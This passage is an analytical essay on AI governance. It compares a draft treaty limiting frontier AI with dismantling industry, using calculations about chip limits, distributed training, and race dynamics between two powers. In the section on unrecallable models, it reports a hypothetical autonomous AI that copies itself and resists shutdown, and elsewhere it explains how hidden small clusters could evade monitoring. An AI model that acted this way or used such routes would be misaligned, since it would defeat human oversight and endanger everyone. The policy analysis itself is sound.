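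General-purpose models of the current kind date from the early 2020s. In 2019, factories, power grids and hospitals served nearly eight billion people without them. Many firms already used narrower AI, such as fraud detection, but the draft treaty would not restrict most of it. The second premise was therefore false for frontier AI until very recently.

A ban on further training would not even require a return to the technology of 2019, since existing models would stay in service. Hospitals and other essential services would keep running, because they cannot depend on models that nobody has trained yet. Investors can depend on future models, and Barnett points out that companies are building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. A ban would cost those investors a great deal of money, and they would lobby against it.

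Kaczynski's claim is also mainly about progress. Even if medicine needs the whole system to advance much, it could continue at its present level after one part stopped advancing. The comparison with electricity has the same limitation. In 1880, few people outside telegraph offices relied on electricity, so a pause would have closed hardly any factories, though it would have deprived later generations of electric light, refrigeration and much else. By 1930, a government could not have switched off the supply without causing immediate harm. If AI follows the same pattern, pausing it could deprive later generations of major benefits, but would be easiest while AI is new.

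The estimated cost of a pause depends on a forecast that AI will drive nearly all economic growth, and on how much of that growth the pause would prevent. During a pause, firms could still spend years adapting existing models to robots and other machines. A chip shortage would slow that work too, because developers train robots partly in computer simulations.

### How dependence could deepen

The second premise may become true. FC describes how cars went from optional to necessary. At first nobody had to own one, and walkers lost nothing. Then people rebuilt their cities around cars until most workers lived too far from their jobs to walk. FC thinks a society becomes dependent on each innovation in this way and can give it up only for something more advanced. In 1995 FC asked readers to imagine what would happen if computers were eliminated, a question that would have worried very few people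 in 1950.

Dependence becomes hard to reverse when people lose the older way of doing things. A hospital that uses AI to draft letters could go back to typing them next week. If it had stopped training radiologists because software read all its scans, it might need a decade to train new ones. Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse and treats it mainly as a political danger. People who rely on AI at work, or who have grown attached to an AI companion, may oppose limits even if they accept that further development is risky.

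Researchers disagree about how quickly this will happen. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", expect even advanced AI to spread slowly. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, rejects this prediction. Slow adoption would give governments more time to limit AI before doing so seriously damaged other services. If adoption is fast, the inseparability claim could become largely true of AI within a few years of being plainly false.

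In *The Technological Society*, Ellul compares technical progress to counting, because one can always add another number, but he applies this only to techniques taken together. A particular technique may run into barriers, although inventors sometimes get past them, as aircraft designers did with the sound barrier. He was thinking of obstacles to invention, not laws, but the general advance of technology still does not guarantee the advance of AI.

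Matlack's *Confronting the Technological Society* (2014) similarly summarises Ellul as arguing that technique as a whole has outgrown human control, even if people can govern individual technologies. Someone could accept this and still sign the draft treaty, which was not designed to address Ellul's larger worry and would do nothing about it.

The inseparability claim is much more convincing within AI. One general-purpose model can tutor a student, find a flaw in a bank's software and write code for its own successor. The chips that run it can also train a new model. Ellul believed that nobody could confine a technology to a limited use and keep it from the public, and AI models that anyone can download are a good example. A government that wants AI to tutor students but not to help build its successor cannot separate those abilities within the model, so it has to restrict training, chips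 or perhaps computing itself.

### A scale of cuts

The choice between limiting AI and dismantling industry is therefore a choice about how far to cut back technology. The table lists five cuts, from the shallowest to the deepest, and each assumes that the shallower ones are already in place.

| What people give up | What they keep | When this is no longer enough |
|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models | Existing models, all chips and all other industry | When someone can train a dangerous model secretly or below the legal ceiling |
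| Unmonitored groups of AI chips | Existing models on monitored chips, and ordinary computers | When the chips that escape monitoring can train or run a dangerous model |
| Making advanced chips | Existing devices until they wear out, and older types of chip | When existing or older chips can do the same |
| General-purpose computing | Power grids, engines, chemicals, and machines with fixed controls | When people build computers again |
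| Industry | Tools that a small community can make and repair | When people build industry again |

The draft treaty combines the two smallest cuts with limits on research. Scher and colleagues also considered decommissioning existing chips and the supply chain that makes them. A country that later decided to build superintelligence might then need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give others much longer to intervene. As long as the chips exist, a country that abandons the treaty could move quickly. Scher and colleagues chose the milder option because it lets people keep using current AI and seems politically easier, but they admit this may be the wrong balance.

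Giving up general-purpose computing would be a far bigger step. A general-purpose computer can run any program that fits in its memory, including an AI model, though perhaps very slowly. If ordinary computers could train or run dangerous AI, governments would have to monitor them or take them away. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring would work, and think it would be morally undesirable even if it did.

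A society without computers could still be an industrial one. In 1950, industrial countries had large power grids, antibiotics, mass-produced cars and jet aircraft, but the world had only a handful of electronic computers. Removing computers now would be much more disruptive than never having had them, because banks, hospitals and grid operators depend on them. But it would not end industrial society, as Kaczynski wanted. Anyone who argues that the danger of AI justifies ending industry must also show that a society with factories and no computers would sooner or later build computers again.

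FC argues that laws, customs and institutions all break down eventually, whereas technical knowledge lasts as long as the civilisation that has it. If a society forbade the genetic engineering of human beings, the technology would still be available when the rule failed. This is a serious objection to any limit that has to last for ever. It has less force against the draft treaty, which would end once researchers could build superintelligence safely. A rule that broke down after sixty years could have lasted long enough if the research had succeeded by then.

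### Positions between a training ban and the end of industry

Several movements reject some modern technology without wanting to end all of it. They are hard to place on the scale because most choose what to reject for reasons other than the danger of AI.

Writers, teachers and others who refuse to use AI hardly affect what it can do. They may reduce demand for it, protect their own skills or make limits on AI more popular. But a frontier developer with enough money can train its next model without them, so refusal is a weaker measure than any cut in the table.

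Amish communities decide which technologies to accept by considering how each would affect family and church life. Practice varies, but many congregations do without grid electricity and keep the telephone in a shed instead of the house. Some use tractor engines to power machinery but do not drive tractors in the fields. These communities have kept some technologies and refused others for generations, which counts against the strongest version of the inseparability claim. But they live in an industrial country that supplies their steel and hospital treatment, and their rules apply only to themselves, whereas a ban on superintelligence has to bind people who want it.

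Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, proposed a test for whole societies in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). A convivial tool is one that people can use freely for their own purposes, without becoming dependent on experts or institutions. He thought the telephone passed, and he did not want to abolish all large-scale production. He would probably have objected to a model that a few companies own and everyone else rents. A small model that people run on their own computers comes closer to his ideal, but inspectors would find that kind hardest to control, and his test doesn't assess whether a tool might kill its users.

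Advocates of degrowth want rich countries to plan a reduction in their use of energy and materials. This would make new data centres harder to justify, but it would not stop frontier AI unless a government also forbade it. A hundred thousand H100 chips need 70 megawatts before cooling, while the United States uses nearly 500 gigawatts of electricity on average. Half of that would still be more than a thousand times what the chips need. A much smaller economy could train advanced AI if its leaders made it a priority.

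Chellis Glendinning's neo-Luddite programme is closest to dismantling, since the electromagnetic technologies that she wanted to remove would presumably have included computers.

### What pushes the cut deeper

A limit that works today may fail later as AI methods and hardware change. Barnett identifies 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

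| Barnett's rating | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI and gains from running models for longer; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of autonomous models |
| Difficult to reverse | Loss of track of existing AI hardware; loss of track of new chip production; distributed training; failure of research restrictions; social dependence and public support for AI; geopolitical change |
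| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; refusal of international inspection; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but all five of the pathways he rates almost impossible to reverse involve methods or software, which people can copy. Inspectors can, at least in principle, find and destroy chips, but they cannot make everyone forget a better training method. This gives the inseparability claim a different basis from Ellul's. AI may become hard to remove even if no factory needs it, because the knowledge and the files have spread.

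Barnett also records that eight of the other fourteen pathways could directly lead to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model. He defines this as a model that could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to build one that could, or be modified to do either. Under this definition, governments might have to act against a system that seems harmless in everyday use.

### Algorithmic progress and the sixteen-chip limit

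Scher and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. Barnett cites estimates of improvement ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A limit on chips would stop working much sooner at the high end of that range.

At 50 per cent utilisation, a group of sixteen H100s, the largest that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, performs about 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in a year. Suppose that some dangerous capability takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today. That is 400 times what the group can do in a year, so the owner has to wait until better methods have cut the requirement by a factor of 400. If *r* is the yearly improvement, the wait is:

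years = log 400 / log *r*

The calculation gives about 5.5 years if efficiency improves threefold each year, and about 1.5 years if it improves sixtyfold. The next table shows the results for other numbers of chips. The tenfold rate is illustrative and lies between the two ends of Barnett's range.

| H100-class chips | Operations in a year | Wait at 3× a year | Wait at 10× a year | Wait at 60× a year |
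|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.7 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.8 years | 1.8 years | 1.0 year |
| 16 | 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5.5 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 1 | 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 8.0 years | 3.8 years | 2.1 years |

The training run would then take another year. At the fastest rate, the owner would do better to wait a little longer and run the chips for only three months, finishing about two years from now.

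Inspectors could respond by lowering the limit. To maintain the same level of protection at the threefold rate, they would have to lower it from sixteen chips to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. After three years, a single H100 would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues conclude more generally that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued. Governments would then face the choice about general-purpose computing.

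Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous capability requires, so the calculation's figure of 10<sup>26</sup> is only an example. Sixteen chips may also have too little memory for the model, and a cap on memory could worsen the shortage. The historical rates come from years when a growing number of researchers could test their ideas on ever larger clusters, so they might not continue under a ban on large training runs.

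Most importantly, the example assumes research goes on as before, whereas the draft treaty would restrict it. If the restrictions cut progress to 1.5× a year, the owner of sixteen chips would have to wait about 15 years, or about 33 years at 1.2× a year. The research limits therefore largely determine how long the chip limit remains useful. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

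Even slow average progress could include a sudden jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of progress at the usual threefold annual rate. At 1.2× a year, it would equal almost eleven years, a third of the 33-year wait, and a jump that size could come from one small group with a good idea. They worry about such jumps because inspectors might have little warning, whereas steady progress would show that the limit was weakening.

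A new kind of AI could need far less computation from the start, and the treaty would then have to change. Developers can also improve some existing models by running them for longer on each problem, which a ceiling on training does not restrict. Barnett offers some reassurance, because a model that needed a lot of computation to become dangerous in this way might still require a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

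### Training across scattered sites

In ordinary training, each chip works on part of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The chips then combine their results before taking the next step. Since they do this over and over, developers keep them in one building and connect them with very fast cables.

Distributed training reduces the need for those cables. In one family of methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites average their copies only occasionally. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights, which take up 200 gigabytes. Sending them over a one-gigabit internet connection takes about 27 minutes. If each training step takes a minute and the sites exchange data after every step, the chips spend nearly all their time waiting. If they exchange data only once every 500 steps, the chips spend about 5 per cent of their time waiting.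 This calculation leaves out technical difficulties, including some loss of training quality, but it shows why inspectors can't rely on slow connections for ever.

Distributed training becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve. With present methods, a group that wanted to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year would need 400 clusters of sixteen chips. These would cost about $200 million at 2025 prices, and hiding them all would be a large undertaking. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after three years the group would need only 15 clusters, worth about $7.5 million. Barnett says that distributed training and algorithmic progress each make the other more dangerous, and that untracked hardware makes both more dangerous. He notes that leading AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on efficient distributed training.

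A ban on making new AI chips would not stop the project quickly, because it could use existing chips. Closer inspection of small clusters and internet traffic would be intrusive, but it would leave factories and power stations alone.

### When AI does the research

The draft treaty relies on governments keeping track of the few thousand people who can advance frontier AI. An AI system that could do the same research would undermine this arrangement, because anyone with the weights could copy it, and inspectors could not track the copies through interviews and job changes as they could with people.

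It would also weaken the distinction between training and inference, because the system's owner could use inference to find a more efficient training method and then train a stronger model with less computation.

Small clusters could do a lot of this work. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion operations to produce each token (a word or part of a word), so sixteen H100s working at a tenth of their full speed could produce about 8,000 tokens a second. A cluster below the monitoring limit could therefore run many copies of an AI researcher at once, though most of their output might be useless, and testing new training methods also takes computation.

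Barnett concludes that an AI system able to run AI research would make restrictions on human researchers far less effective, and he reports that AI companies are racing to build one. Anthropic's results in quantum circuits and cryptography show AI doing original technical work in other fields, but they do not establish that it can run a whole programme of AI research. If it can, algorithmic progress could speed up even under a treaty whose drafters expected it to slow that progress.

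Governments would then have to monitor inference as well. They could require monitored chips to run only approved models, or check for forbidden uses such as AI research. Either way, people would lose some access to existing AI.

### Models that cannot be recalled

A dangerous model would be hard to recall even before its release, because ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, along with earlier saved versions. Someone could steal a copy before a government began to watch the developer. Barnett thinks it could become effectively impossible to stop people from using the model if its weights became public and it could run on an unmonitored cluster.

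Barnett's most extreme case is an autonomous model that could obtain computing power, copy itself to new machines and resist attempts to shut it down. Such a model might spread widely without being able to do much harm. But if it were catastrophically dangerous, governments would have to find every machine running it. Barnett cites a RAND report on whether they could respond by shutting down the global internet. He thinks even measures like this might fail.

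In this case, limiting AI would do some of the same damage to industrial society as dismantling it. Hospitals, banks and power companies rely on computer networks, and a long shutdown would harm people who had never used AI. This is the best evidence for the inseparability claim, but it applies to a situation that early limits are meant to prevent. Dismantling would be no easier, because its supporters would have to shut down the same computers worldwide and the rest of industry too.

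## Whether competition defeats every limit

Limits on AI are easiest to enforce if adopted early, but at that point rivals could still gain by racing ahead. Kaczynski thought competition makes adopting such limits impossible, because any state or firm that holds back falls behind one that doesn't. The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, think much the same, although they welcome the result. If they are right, even a treaty with excellent inspectors could fail, because no government would sign it or stay in it for long.

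### Why Kaczynski thinks nobody can steer a society

Kaczynski (2020), in *Anti-Tech Revolution*, makes his case in two chapters, one on prediction and one on competition. The chapter on prediction runs roughly as follows:

1. Leaders can steer a society only if they can predict how it will react to their decisions.
2. Beyond the short term, nobody can reliably predict how a complex society will react.
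3. Leaders who could predict it would still disagree about where to go, lack the power to get there, and hand over to successors with other aims.
4. Therefore no society can guide its own development over the long term.

Most of Kaczynski's evidence for the second premise comes from history. In the sixth century BC, the Athenian statesman Solon freed the serfs of Attica, and the resulting labour shortage led the Athenians to buy and capture many slaves. American reformers banned alcohol in 1919. The ban cut drinking by 60 to 70 per cent, but smuggling made criminal gangs rich, and the country repealed the ban in 1933. Kaczynski blames such unexpected results on complexity. He cites an estimate that planners would have to solve some 60 trillion simultaneous equations just to set rational prices for the American economy.

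He adds an example from mathematics, in which the formula 3.7 × *x* × (1 − *x*) turns a number *x* between 0 and 1 into another number, which goes back into the formula, and so on. Nothing in the process is random, yet a small error in the starting number grows by roughly 40 per cent a step on average. An error of one in a million makes the forecast useless after about 40 steps, and making the starting number a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only about 20 steps. Mathematicians call such behaviour chaotic. Kaczynski thinks a modern society must contain at least some chaotic parts that can affect the whole. Better computers wouldn't help, because they are part of the society and make it more complex.

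Kaczynski argues that a society cannot be steered the way a driver steers a car down a rough hillside, correcting each drift without predicting the whole route, because a society has no single driver. Harry Truman said he spent most of his time as president persuading people to do what they ought to have done anyway. Dictators also have less freedom than they appear to. Fidel Castro had enormous personal authority but could not end the Cuban economy's dependence on sugar. In theory, a society might find a wise ruler followed by an unbroken line of equally wise successors with the same values, but Kaczynski dismisses this as fantasy, and the historical record supports him.

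Kaczynski's argument counts heavily against planning a whole society's future, but less against a single prohibition, which only has to avoid one danger. He accepts that officials can manage some things in the short term if they have plenty of data, as when they use interest rates to control inflation. His example of Prohibition can support either side. The ban greatly reduced drinking, as intended. But a ban on superintelligence that stopped 60 or 70 per cent of attempts would fail, because one success might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

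### Why he thinks restraint loses

The chapter on competition concerns what Kaczynski calls self-propagating systems. A self-propagating system is anything that tends to promote its own survival and spread, such as a wolf pack, a corporation, a nation or a political movement. Its members need not intend this, any more than bees intend to preserve the hive. He states seven propositions about such systems, and the argument he builds on them comes down to five steps:

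1. Self-propagating systems compete, and natural selection favours those that are best at surviving and spreading.
2. In the short term, selection favours systems that pursue immediate advantage with little regard for later consequences.
3. The parts of a larger system come to depend on it, because a part that spends resources preparing for its collapse falls behind the others.
4. Fast transport and communication let some systems operate across the whole world, and power concentrates in a small number of them.
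5. Armed with modern technology, these few compete so recklessly that they destroy the conditions on which complex life depends.

He illustrates the second step with small rival kingdoms in a forest. A kingdom that clears more land can grow more food and support a larger army, so it conquers neighbours that spare their trees. Eventually the whole region is deforested and all the kingdoms collapse. As a hypothetical example, if two kingdoms start with equal populations, and the reckless one grows by 3 per cent a year while the careful one grows by 1 per cent, the reckless one will have about 2.7 times as many people after fifty years. For Kaczynski, a country that gave up advanced AI for safety would be in the careful kingdom's position.

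Kaczynski argues that agreements between rivals to stop competing are easy to talk about but very hard to conclude or enforce, and he points out that the leading powers have failed to eliminate war or nuclear weapons. He gives three reasons why peace would not last even if they succeeded. The world would still be so closely connected that a breakdown in one place could spread everywhere. Allies who no longer faced an outside enemy would turn on one another. And new rivals would keep appearing, from criminal networks to corporations.

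Animals seem to be a counterexample, because millions of cells cooperate inside each body. Kaczynski replies that this cooperation evolved over hundreds of millions of years, through enormous numbers of animals, most of the failures dying out along the way. He argues that the world has only one set of global powers, perhaps a few dozen or a few hundred, and that a handful of failures could wreck everything before a stable arrangement had time to evolve.

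He admits that he can't prove his propositions and that rational people may disagree with them.

### What selection leaves open

Whether the careful kingdom survives depends on how soon the soil fails. With the same growth rates, the reckless kingdom is only 1.2 times as large after ten years. If its harvests collapsed then, the careful kingdom could well outlast it. Selection therefore favours recklessness when the harm comes late, as it does with climate change. Many advocates of limits on AI expect a catastrophe within years. A government that shared their fear would have a short-term reason to hold back, much as it has to avoid a war it expects to lose.

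AI is harder to restrain than logging in one respect. A kingdom that ruins its soil by logging mainly harms itself, so its more careful neighbours may take over the region. An AI catastrophe could kill the careful along with the reckless, leaving no careful societies to take over. Governments would have to act on a forecast of the danger, because they could not learn from someone else's disaster.

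Kaczynski's answer about animals also weakens his second step. He says that natural selection works poorly among a few dozen global powers because there are too few of them. If so, it also eliminates cautious powers less reliably, and the decisions of particular leaders matter more. He could reply that a powerful state needs to win only one war to eliminate a cautious rival. But he would then have to show that the rival's restraint had made it weak enough to lose.

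Competition removes states that fall too far behind, but it doesn't make the survivors identical. Countries with very different laws, taxes and armies have existed side by side for generations. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a more moderate form of the argument, which he called military–economic adaptationism. He argued that military and economic competition limits the technologies and institutions societies can keep, and that how much choice remains depends on the scale at which one looks. Someone who studies one firm over a decade sees people choosing between designs, while someone who studies many states over centuries sees mostly the survivors of competition. Kaczynski could therefore be right about the next thousand years but wrong about the next thirty, and the draft treaty might only have to last for decades.

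The pressure also varies, though Kaczynski treats it as constant. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid attack or coercion by other countries, and that this pressure changes over time with the structure of the international system. They study technology that mostly comes from abroad, so their work doesn't tell us how two leaders in AI would behave, but it does suggest that less hostility between governments could make restraint less risky.

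### Unpredictability and forecasts of doom

Kaczynski's two chapters are hard to reconcile. In one, he says that nobody can reliably predict the long-term future of a complex society in any detail. In the other, he predicts that if the technological system keeps developing, it will in all probability leave a dead planet on which perhaps only bacteria, algae and other very simple organisms survive.

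He has a partial defence, because he allows imprecise long-term predictions and says that people can more safely predict that a plan will fail than that it will succeed. This helps his claim that attempts to steer society will go wrong. But a society can go wrong in many ways that leave more than microbes alive, and predicting that only microbes will survive requires the sort of foresight he says nobody has. He also suggests that his theory would explain why astronomers have found no radio signals from other civilisations, because they all destroyed themselves. The silence would be equally likely if such civilisations were very rare.

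Advocates of a limit on AI cannot be certain about the future either, but they don't need to be. A cap can be worth having if the chance of catastrophe is a few per cent, provided its drawbacks are small enough, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Ending industry would itself do enormous and nearly certain harm, so justifying it requires far more confidence in the forecast.

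### Mechanize and the claim that AI is inevitable

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, reach a similar view of competition from a different starting point. Matthew Barnett is not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*. The essay is a clear example of technological determinism, the view that technologies arrive and shape society largely regardless of what people choose. It compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

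The argument that competition defeats every limit begins with simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for making aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Without Bell, somebody else would have invented the telephone. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) had earlier made much the same argument, suggesting that if we could replay history, the same inventions would appear in much the same order.

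Their other evidence is that separate societies developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been separated from the Old World for more than 10,000 years, yet they also had irrigation, street grids, professional soldiers and tax collectors. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a society's problems.

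Simultaneous invention shows that the world does not depend on any particular inventor, but not that a rule binding all inventors must fail. Nobody had forbidden Hall or Héroult to make aluminium, and neither relied on equipment that only a few factories could produce, as AI developers rely on thousands of specialised chips. The authors estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They take this as evidence that inventions follow quickly once the conditions exist. But it also means that whoever controls the computing power can delay the invention, which is how the draft treaty is supposed to work.

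The evidence from separate societies has a selection problem. *No True Scotland*, an essay on whether history had to take the technological path it did, points out that anyone who defines a civilisation by its stone monuments and standing armies will find that all civilisations had them. The North American city of Cahokia grew into a complex, hierarchical society without a writing system. Around the second century, builders in what is now Peshawar put up wooden towers at least 400 feet high, which later burned down after lightning strikes, and many other achievements must have been lost in similar ways. The essay describes a similar bias in arguments from competition, since historians mostly know about the states that won. The Aztecs lacked iron weapons, warhorses and ocean-going ships, so they differed from the Spanish in the technologies that mattered most when the two fought.

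Such cases show that early societies could follow different paths, but modern competition may allow less variation. *No True Scotland* discusses the economic historian Robert Heilbroner's view that capitalism made the course of technology much more regular than it had been in ancient China or Rome, but doubts that the break was so sharp. Even if that doubt is justified, two governments that monitor each other's data centres have much less room to differ than societies that had never met.

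Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil accept that countries can limit some technologies. They say that countries can restrict nuclear power because coal and gas are available instead, and that the world has so far prevented human cloning, which would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think restraint fails when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming military or economic advantage that nothing else can provide. Their argument about AI therefore depends on how much a country would lose by going without it.

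A country that limits AI might lose a great deal. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as a rise in world output of at least 30 per cent a year. If one country grew at that rate while an equally rich neighbour grew at 3 per cent, it would be about ten times as rich as the neighbour after ten years. Few governments would accept that gap for long. But the calculation assumes that the faster country keeps control of its AI. People who want limits fear that it would lose control, in which case it would gain no such lead. The disagreement with Mechanize is therefore largely about safety and only partly about whether people can control technology.

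Two of the three authors, Erdil and Besiroglu, were also less certain two years earlier, when they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They thought regulation could prevent it, although this would generally require lasting global coordination, which might be infeasible. The 2025 essay does not discuss this estimate and says flatly that efforts to prevent such a technology will fail. Both claims could be true, since automation could still arrive after 2100, but an outcome that may be a century away is a weak reason to give up on limits now.

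Mechanize and Kaczynski agree that people cannot stop technology piece by piece. Kaczynski thinks its continued growth will be a disaster, so he wants to end the whole system. Mechanize expects cures for disease, longer lives and great wealth, so it wants to go faster. Neither recommendation follows from inevitability alone. Even if full automation is inevitable, we can't conclude from this whether 2030 would be a better date than 2060. To justify going faster, Mechanize needs its separate argument that automation is good, which depends on AI being safe.

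In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Workshop Labs co-founder Luke Drago rejects total determinism and argues that people can achieve differential development, which means advancing some technologies ahead of others. *human agency at stake* discusses another reply, which accepts a form of determinism but holds that accidents of history still matter and that technological paths diverge. Under either view, safety research could come before superintelligence, and a temporary limit on AI requires only that this order be possible.

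### A race between two powers

A simple game shows how competition and danger interact. Two powers each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. All the numbers are illustrative, and higher ones are better:

- If both hold back, each gets 5.
- If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0.
- If both race, each gets 4.
- If anyone races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe, in which case both get −100 instead.

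A power that races alone gets 10 with probability 1 − *p* and −100 with probability *p*, an average of 10 − 110*p*. The table gives each power's average result, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | −100*p*, 10 − 110*p* |
| **A races** | 10 − 110*p*, −100*p* | 4 − 104*p*, 4 − 104*p* |

Suppose first that racing is safe, so *p* is zero. A then does better by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 10 instead of 5, and if B races, A gets 4 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both race and get 4 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the situation Kaczynski and Mechanize describe.

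The danger changes A's best choice if B holds back. A then does better to hold back too when *p* exceeds about 4.5 per cent, because 10 − 110*p* is then less than 5. If B races, A should still race, because the catastrophe may happen whatever A does, and if it doesn't, A gets 4 by racing instead of 0 by holding back. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will and to race if it is not. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both hold back and one in which both race.

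How confident A has to be depends on the risk. If *s* is the probability that B will hold back, A should do the same when:

*s* > 4(1 − *p*) / (106*p* − 1)

| Risk of catastrophe | A's result if it races alone | Confidence A needs before holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8 | No confidence is enough |
| 5% | 4.5 | 88% |
| 10% | −1 | 38% |
| 20% | −12 | 16% |
| 50% | −45 | 4% |

At a 5 per cent risk, a small doubt about the rival is enough to restart the race. At 20 per cent, A should hold back even if it thinks B will probably cheat. Inspections matter most in the middle of the range, where better information about the rival can change a government's decision.

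### Which assumptions matter

The claim that racing is always the best reply to racing depends on the game's assumption that two racers are no more dangerous than one. Suppose a lone racer has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a second racer raised the total risk above about 13.5 per cent, A would do better to hold back even while B raced. If each project had an independent 10 per cent chance, the total would be 19 per cent, so A should hold back. A second racer could also add to the danger by making both sides hurry and skip safety tests.

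Governments also have to agree that the risk is serious. If A puts it at 10 per cent and B puts it at 2 per cent, B will race regardless. If A knows this, A will also race in the basic game, despite its fears. Two governments with the same goals could therefore still race because they disagree about the evidence.

The size of the prize matters too. If a lone winner got 50 instead of 10, holding back would be the best reply to a rival's restraint only when the risk of catastrophe exceeded 30 per cent. A leader who thinks superintelligence would bring permanent world power might see the race this way. With the prize still at 10, but a catastrophe counted as −1,000 instead of −100, the threshold would drop to about 0.5 per cent. Anyone who gives great weight to future generations would assign extinction a number like −1,000.

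Restraint gets harder as the number of rival powers grows. If nine rivals each independently have a 95 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all nine do so is about 63 per cent. Frontier AI currently depends on a few chip suppliers and a few countries, so an agreement now would have to satisfy fewer parties than it might later.

The game also has only one round, whereas governments deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheating. At a risk of 2 per cent, racing is the better choice in a single round, and a power that cheats gets 7.8 instead of 5, a gain of 2.8. If its rival then races in every later round, the cheat gets about 1.9 each time instead of 5, a loss of 3.1. A government that cares about the next few rounds would do better to keep its word, even before it counts the danger from the extra rounds of racing. Competitors can bind themselves in this way without a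 world government. The arrangement fails if the first cheat wins outright, as many people expect with superintelligence, because there are no later rounds in which to punish it. Inspectors would therefore have to detect cheating before the project succeeded.

### Replacing the limit with dismantling

Suppose that in the same game, when both powers dismantle industry, each gets −50 instead of 5, because so many people would lose their food, medicine and work. A power that races while its rival dismantles still gets 10 − 110*p*, so dismantling is the best reply to dismantling only when *p* exceeds about 55 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for a limit on AI.

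Even this may be too generous, because a country that kept its factories while its rival gave them up would have an overwhelming military advantage, so the prize for racing alone would probably be larger. If that prize were 50, the bar would rise to about 67 per cent. The pressure that Kaczynski thinks will defeat any limit on AI would be even stronger on governments that tried to dismantle industry by agreement, and he proposes a revolution instead.

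The result depends heavily on the −50. Someone who thought life without industry was only as bad as the worst peaceful outcome in the game would give it 0, which would put the bar at about 9 per cent. Kaczynski, who believed that industrial life destroys freedom and dignity, might give life without industry a positive number. How much harm dismantling would do is a large question in itself, but a reader who expects mass starvation will not choose a number near zero.

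A supporter of dismantling can object that the comparison unfairly assumes that the limit on AI lasts. The limit could instead collapse into a race between the two powers, which gives each an average of −58.4 when the risk is 60 per cent, compared with −50 for dismantling. At that risk, the limit would need about an 87 per cent chance of collapsing before dismantling became the better choice, even if dismantling was certain to last. If the risk was below about 52 per cent, even a limit that was sure to collapse would be better than dismantling, because the race would be less bad than −50. So even if competition makes a limit look fragile, dismantling is not necessarily the better choice.

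### What a pause by one country would buy

A government that can't get an agreement could pause alone. One estimate is that a pause by the United States alone would delay AI progress by about six months. If American developers are six months ahead and stop, the most advanced AI in the world stops improving until a Chinese developer catches up and takes the lead.

The research group Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The six-month figure is therefore plausible but could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Such comparisons rely on models outsiders can test, so they may miss a larger lead inside American companies or a secret Chinese project.

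The gap may also poorly predict what would happen after a pause. Chinese developers learn from American models and published research, so they might slow down without new ones. They could also speed up if American researchers or investors moved to China. If AI begins to accelerate AI research, six months will bring more progress than it did in 2023, making the same lead more valuable to keep and more useful as time to prepare.

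Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil accept that bans can delay a technology and regard this as a small concession. Its size depends on what people do with the delay. In the two-power game, when both sides race, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 1.04 units to each of them. A pause that sets a power back one unit therefore makes up for that loss if it lowers the risk of the eventual race by about one percentage point. Six months is longer than the draft treaty's 120-day deadline for registering chips, though negotiating the treaty would probably take more than six months. A pause that nobody used for research or diplomacy would only postpone the danger and give away the lead.

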